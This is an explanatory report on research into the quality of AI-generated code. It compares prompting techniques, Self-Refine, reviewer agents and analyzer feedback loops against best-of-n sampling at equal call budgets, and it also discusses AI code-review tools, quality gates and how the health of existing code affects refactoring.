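Kadam reviewed 628 studies of these techniques and some training methods. In 76% of the reported results, the technique improved the quality it targeted. But only 70 of the studies measured any other quality, and 28% of the results came without a clear report of whether the code still worked. Kadam then re-ran some of the techniques on the same models with equal computing budgets, and most of their advantage disappeared.

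### Why budgets have to match

Many techniques call the model several times. In Self-Refine, the model writes a program, criticizes it and then revises it, which takes three calls. Comparing the result with a single program doesn't separate the effect of the criticism from the effect of the extra calls. Extra calls can help even without criticism, because a model writes a somewhat different program each time and the user can keep the best one.

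Suppose a model's programs for some task are equally likely to contain one, two, three, four or five issues, an average of three. If a team asks for four programs and keeps the one with the fewest issues, it can expect

1 + (4/5)⁴ + (3/5)⁴ + (2/5)⁴ + (1/5)⁴ ≈ 1.57 issues

A technique that uses four calls and leaves two issues is worse than picking the best of four programs, even though it leaves a third fewer issues than a single program.

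### Best-of-n sampling, step by step

Best-of-n sampling is this picking procedure, with n standing for the number of programs. Kadam's version works as follows:

1. The model writes n programs for the same task. For the open models, Kadam raised the temperature, a setting that makes the output more random, so that the programs would differ.
2. A script runs each program on the examples in the task description and discards those that fail. It doesn't use the hidden tests.
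3. Three analysis tools inspect the remaining programs. Pylint looks for style problems and likely mistakes, Bandit for security faults, and Safety for libraries with known vulnerabilities.
4. The script multiplies each finding by a weight, adds up the results and keeps the program with the lowest total.

Here is an example with invented weights of 1 for a maintainability finding and 3 for a security finding:

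| Program | Task examples | Maintainability findings | Security findings | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Passes | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| B | Fails | 0 | 0 | Discarded |
| C | Passes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| D | Passes | 3 | 1 | 6 |

The script keeps program C. Program D has fewer findings, but its security fault counts three times. Program B might be an empty function, which the script would keep if step 2 didn't remove it.

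The procedure selects from programs that the model would have written anyway, without prompting it for better code. Any gain therefore shows that the model's first attempt is often not its best.

Step 2 is the weak point, because a task description usually contains only a few examples. A short program that handles those examples and not much else gives the tools little to flag. This may be why hidden-test results sometimes got worse with more samples. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, Gemma 4 31B's pass rate fell from 96.1% with one program to 90.9% with the best of 16, while gpt-oss-120b's rose from 81.3% to 87.0%.

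### Results at equal budgets

Kadam's main experiment used four models and ran everything three times. The table gives maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, counted by SonarQube. "Retrieval" adds passages from style guides and examples of secure code to the prompt. The "reviewer agent" is the same model in a separate conversation, with a list of points to check. When allowed four calls, the instruction, planning and retrieval methods also generate four programs and rank them as described above.

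| Technique | Calls | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt only | 1 | 21.4 | 29.2 | 26.5 | 28.9 |
| Quality instruction | 1 | 26.6 | 33.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
| Plan first | 1 | 26.9 | 37.2 | 27.8 | 35.1 |
| Quality instruction | 4 | 20.0 | 27.1 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| Plan first | 4 | 18.7 | 27.0 | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| Self-Refine | 4 | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
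| Reviewer agent | 4 | 17.8 | 25.8 | 23.1 | 24.0 |
| Retrieval | 4 | 17.3 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 22.5 |
| Best-of-n | 4 | 15.3 | 21.8 | 19.2 | 20.7 |
| Analyzer loop | 4 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 10.8 |

When each model was called only once, an instruction to write better code added 4.0 to 7.1 issues per 1,000 lines across all four models. The programs also became 9% to 14% longer. But they weren't clearly harder to read, as cognitive complexity hardly changed and a language model acting as judge rated them about the same as before.

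The instruction could add little, because the benchmarks' own prompts already included a requirement such as clear names or a maximum length. It was also general, whereas the prompt that lowered structural erosion by a third or more in SlopCodeBench was a detailed list of habits to avoid. The two results are compatible if models respond to specific prohibitions but not to a general reminder that quality matters.

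Compared with generating a single program, Self-Refine removed 0.9 to 4.1 issues per 1,000 lines, while best-of-n removed 6.1 to 8.2 with the same call budget. Self-Refine and the reviewer agent don't always use their full budget because they stop when they find nothing more to fix, and the techniques that work in rounds used only about 60% of their calls on average. But even with a budget of 16 calls, Self-Refine and the reviewer agent left more issues on every model than best-of-n did with four.

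The ranking in best-of-n uses some of the same tools that feed SonarQube's count, which gives it an unfair advantage in the table above. Kadam therefore also compared the techniques on four measures that the ranking doesn't use: cognitive complexity, the judge's rating, and two benchmarks that test whether code is both working and secure. Four measures on four models make 16 comparisons for each technique:

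| Technique | Better than best-of-n | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality instruction | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Plan first | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Reviewer agent | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Retrieval | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Analyzer loop | 1 | 10 | 5 |

Most of the comparisons for the reviewer agent and retrieval are ties. Human raters couldn't distinguish the techniques either, as the average ratings were all within 0.19 points of best-of-n on a five-point scale, which is less than the margin of error. The competing techniques add little that a team couldn't get by sampling more programs and running its usual analysis tools, although best-of-n isn't dramatically better than they are.

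Best-of-n also raised some scores that weren't used in the ranking, including the judge's rating for all four models, but it didn't reliably make code faster. From a single program to the best of 16, the EvalPerf score fell from 78.1 to 74.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 and rose from 73.4 to 77.8 for Gemma 4 26B.

### Feeding the analyzer's findings back to the model

The analyzer loop is the only technique in the first table that clearly beats best-of-n on issue counts. In each round, it prompts the model to revise its program using up to three findings, security problems first. It keeps the revision only if it still passes the task's examples and has fewer findings than before.

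The loop removed 61% to 64% of the maintainability issues in a single program. Cognitive complexity changed by less than 9%, and with Claude Opus 5.5 it rose slightly. A model can delete an unused variable or rename another without simplifying the function that contains them.

Kadam emphasizes that the judge gave the loop's code lower ratings than best-of-n's on every model. This is easy to misread as harm. Compared with a single program, the judge rated the loop's code higher on three of the four models:

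| Judge's rating (1–5) | Claude Opus 5.5 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single program | 4.30 | 3.55 | 3.74 | 3.96 |
| Analyzer loop | 4.53 | 3.75 | 3.94 | 3.84 |
| Best-of-n | 4.73 | 3.92 | 4.48 | 4.27 |

The loop therefore usually improved the code a little, far less than a 60% drop in issues suggests.

The loop may also break working programs. On HumanEval+, it lowered the pass rates of three models by 5 to 10 points. Those problems are old and probably in the training data. On problems from programming contests held after the models were trained, the loop made no clear difference. On the repository tasks of DeepSWE, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.2% with the loop and 75.2% without it. The other three models solved fewer than a fifth of those tasks without the loop, so their scores had little room to fall.

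### Sixty-six techniques against one baseline

Kadam also ran 66 prominent techniques from the literature on Gemma 4 31B, including ten that retrain the model, and compared each with best-of-n on the main measure of the quality it targets. CodeChain, a self-revision method, did better by more than the margin of error, 43 techniques showed no clear difference, and 22 did worse. Chance alone would produce about two wins and two losses in 66 comparisons, so CodeChain's win may be luck, but most of the 22 losses are probably real.

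The best-of-n baseline used about four calls per task, while many of the techniques that work through prompts or training use one or two. When Kadam matched the number of calls more closely, the number of techniques with better average scores than best-of-n on every measure of their target rose only from 16 to 19. Still, a team that can make only one call per task gets no benefit from best-of-n, and 51 of the 66 techniques scored better than a single ordinary program.

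Some published successes also depend on a favorable measure. All 22 efficiency techniques made programs run faster on EffiBench, but only nine improved the steadier EvalPerf score. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code with fewer warnings than best-of-n did, but only six produced more code that was both secure and working.

### Thirteen models compared

Choosing a different model is also a deployment decision. Across the 13 current models that Kadam tested, those that solved more contest problems had fewer maintainability issues, with a correlation of −0.96. Three much weaker models widen the range of capability, but the correlation is still −0.93 without them. Code efficiency was almost unrelated to capability.

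Issue counts ranged from 21.1 per 1,000 lines for Gemini 4 Argon to 29.2 for gpt-oss-120b. Taking the best of four programs from gpt-oss-120b closed most of that gap, lowering its count to 21.8. That is about the same as a single program from Claude Opus 5.5, although the judge still rated Opus's code higher (4.30 to 3.92).

The simplest training explanation does not easily account for this pattern. If training rewards only passing tests, there is no obvious reason for issues that no test detects to decline as models improve. Companies may also use other rewards, or models may write tidier code as they get better at solving hard problems.

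Kadam reports a similar link between ability and structure in repository work, but some of the scores are hard to reconcile with public results. Kadam reports an erosion score of 0.33 for Claude Opus 5.5 on SlopCodeBench, whereas the benchmark's public leaderboard gives 0.50 to 0.70 for the same model. On GSO, Kadam has the model solving 21.2% of the tasks, about half the public score of the older Claude Opus 4.7. Different agent software or settings may be responsible. Until somebody explains the differences, the function-level results are more reliable.

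Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.1% on FrontierCode, close to the published score. About 59% of its patches met the correctness requirements. It lost 41 points for failing those requirements and six on the remaining quality criteria.

### One author and mostly automatic measures

Kadam is the only author of this large study and works for Cerby, which paid for it. The paper discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 screened 6,942 titles and abstracts, judged most of the full papers and extracted their results. An engineer who repeated a sample of the decisions agreed with the model on 91% of the titles and abstracts and 80% of the full papers. Any errors the model made affect the counts from the literature but not the experiments.

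Claude Opus 5.5 was both one of the models tested and the main judge. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, mostly agreed with it. Kadam and a colleague also rated several hundred programs without knowing which technique had produced them, and their ratings tracked the judge's fairly well, though all the human raters worked at Cerby.

A larger limitation is that nobody had to maintain the code. Analysis tools, a judge and quick human ratings all measure how code looks. The tasks were mostly single Python functions, so duplication across files and poor architecture couldn't appear. Kadam scored the maintainability of every program, including those that failed their tests, so a technique that produces short, broken code could look better than it is.

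### Quality gates and project instructions

A quality gate is an automatic check that a change must pass before anyone can merge it. The analyzer loop is in effect a gate that also gives the model feedback on what to fix. Its results suggest that teams will get code that passes the gate but that people won't always accept. Kadam cites a user study in which reviewers rejected 55% of the automatic revisions that had passed CodeQL, a widely used analysis tool.

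Gates that also run tests have done better, but their results are mixed. Kadam describes an experiment in which a loop used Pylint and Bandit and kept a revision only if it improved an overall score. This raised the share of working programs from 38% to 48%. Another system reduced security warnings, but its pass rate fell from 91% to 88%.

Functional tests are not enough to establish that code is secure. On SusVibes, a benchmark of real repository tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's code passed the functional tests on 95% of tasks but the security tests on 57%. A team that merged all code that passed its functional tests would accept insecure code on almost four tasks in ten.

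These are all laboratory results. Evidence from companies is much weaker because DORA's surveys and Faros AI's usage data conflict on whether strong engineering practices protect a team's code.

Many teams write their rules in an instruction file that the agent reads at the start of each task. After adopting agents, complexity rose less in open-source projects that had such files, but the evidence that the files caused the difference is weak. Agents also don't reliably follow instructions. Kadam cites CIFE, a benchmark of 1,000 programming tasks with explicit constraints, on which models fully complied in 39% to 66% of cases.

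A rule that a tool can check, such as a limit on function length, is therefore safer in an automated gate than in an instruction file. Rules about design are harder to enforce this way. Asking an agent to clean up the code afterwards can break the program. On SWE-NFI, a benchmark of non-functional improvements that Kadam also cites, at most 70% of the agents' valid changes kept the program working as before.

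### Review and the size of changes

Many teams now have an AI tool review changes before or instead of a person. At the company that doubled its output, automated review spread to most pull requests while human review declined. *CodeReviewBench* (2026) used data from March and April 2026 to measure such tools' recall, the share of the benchmark's known issues that a tool reports, and precision, the share of the tool's reports that are correct.

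| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| CodeRabbit | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Sourcery | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Greptile | 0.73 | 0.37 |

These six had the best balance of the two measures, and none found more than half of the issues. The best tool depends on whether a team minds missed issues or false alarms more. For every 100 real issues, CodeRabbit would find 50 and raise about 40 false alarms, while Greptile would find 37 and raise about 14. CodeRabbit ranks first when the score favors recall and eighth when it favors precision.

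A tool with these numbers is a useful addition to human review but a poor replacement for it. However, the benchmark doesn't show how many of the issues a person would have found. There is also no strong evidence on how much human review helps with AI-written code. Xia and Miller found that agents' code changed sooner in projects that merged more work without review, but such projects may differ in other ways.

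The case for limiting the size of each change is also indirect. In Liu and colleagues' data, a small share of AI commits introduced all the issues. Splitting such a commit into five smaller ones would help only if reviewers read small changes more carefully, or if the agent made fewer mistakes on smaller tasks. Testing this would require giving the same agent the same work with and without a size limit, then comparing the merged code.

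### The health of the existing code

A team's existing code may also affect how well a model works. The consultancy Thoughtworks reported in 2025 that AI tools seemed to do better on well-structured code. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 5,000 Python programs that people had written for programming competitions. Half scored at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, CodeScene's measure of code smells, and half scored lower. All were 60 to 120 lines long, which limited the effect of length.

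The researchers asked six language models, and also Claude Code, to refactor the programs, which means improving their structure without changing what they do. They counted a program as broken if it failed any of its tests afterwards. The models were 15% to 30% less likely to break healthy programs than unhealthy ones. CodeHealth also predicted breakage better than the number of lines or a measure of how predictable the code was to each model.

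The study has a comparison group, but the two groups contain different programs, which may differ in difficulty. People may write tangled code because a problem is hard, and code that solves a hard problem may also be easier to break. Many of the "unhealthy" programs scored only slightly below 9, so the results provide little evidence about very bad code. The programs were also single-file contest entries, which are very different from a company's billing system.

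Tornhill founded CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth tool, and the company's marketing makes much stronger claims than the paper. If healthy code carries 15% to 30% less risk, as the paper's summary states, unhealthy code carries 18% to 43% more, since 1 / 0.85 = 1.18 and 1 / 0.70 = 1.43. CodeScene's press release *AI Coding Assistants Increase Defect Risk by 30% in Unhealthy Code* (2026) puts the increase at "at least 30 percent", and its *AI Playbook 2026* (2026) puts it at 60% or more. A 60% increase would require a 37.5% reduction, which is outside the paper's range. In both documents, CodeScene extrapolates that the risk in old business systems is probably far higher. The press release also says that the travel company loveholidays has validated CodeScene's approach in practice, but this is a case report from one company, presented by its supplier.

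The basic finding is still plausible, and it matters for technical debt. If models make more mistakes in tangled code and leave code more tangled than they found it, each change raises the risk of mistakes in the next. But in Patel and colleagues' experiment on real repositories, standard measures of structure mostly failed to predict where agents had trouble, so CodeHealth may not work as well on real repositories.

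In its advice to managers, *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* describes AI coding as relatively safe for prototypes and other new projects, where there is no old code to damage. That is probably true of prototypes that a team throws away, but it may not be true if the team keeps extending them. The agents in SlopCodeBench all started with an empty folder, and their programs usually deteriorated within eight rounds of changes.
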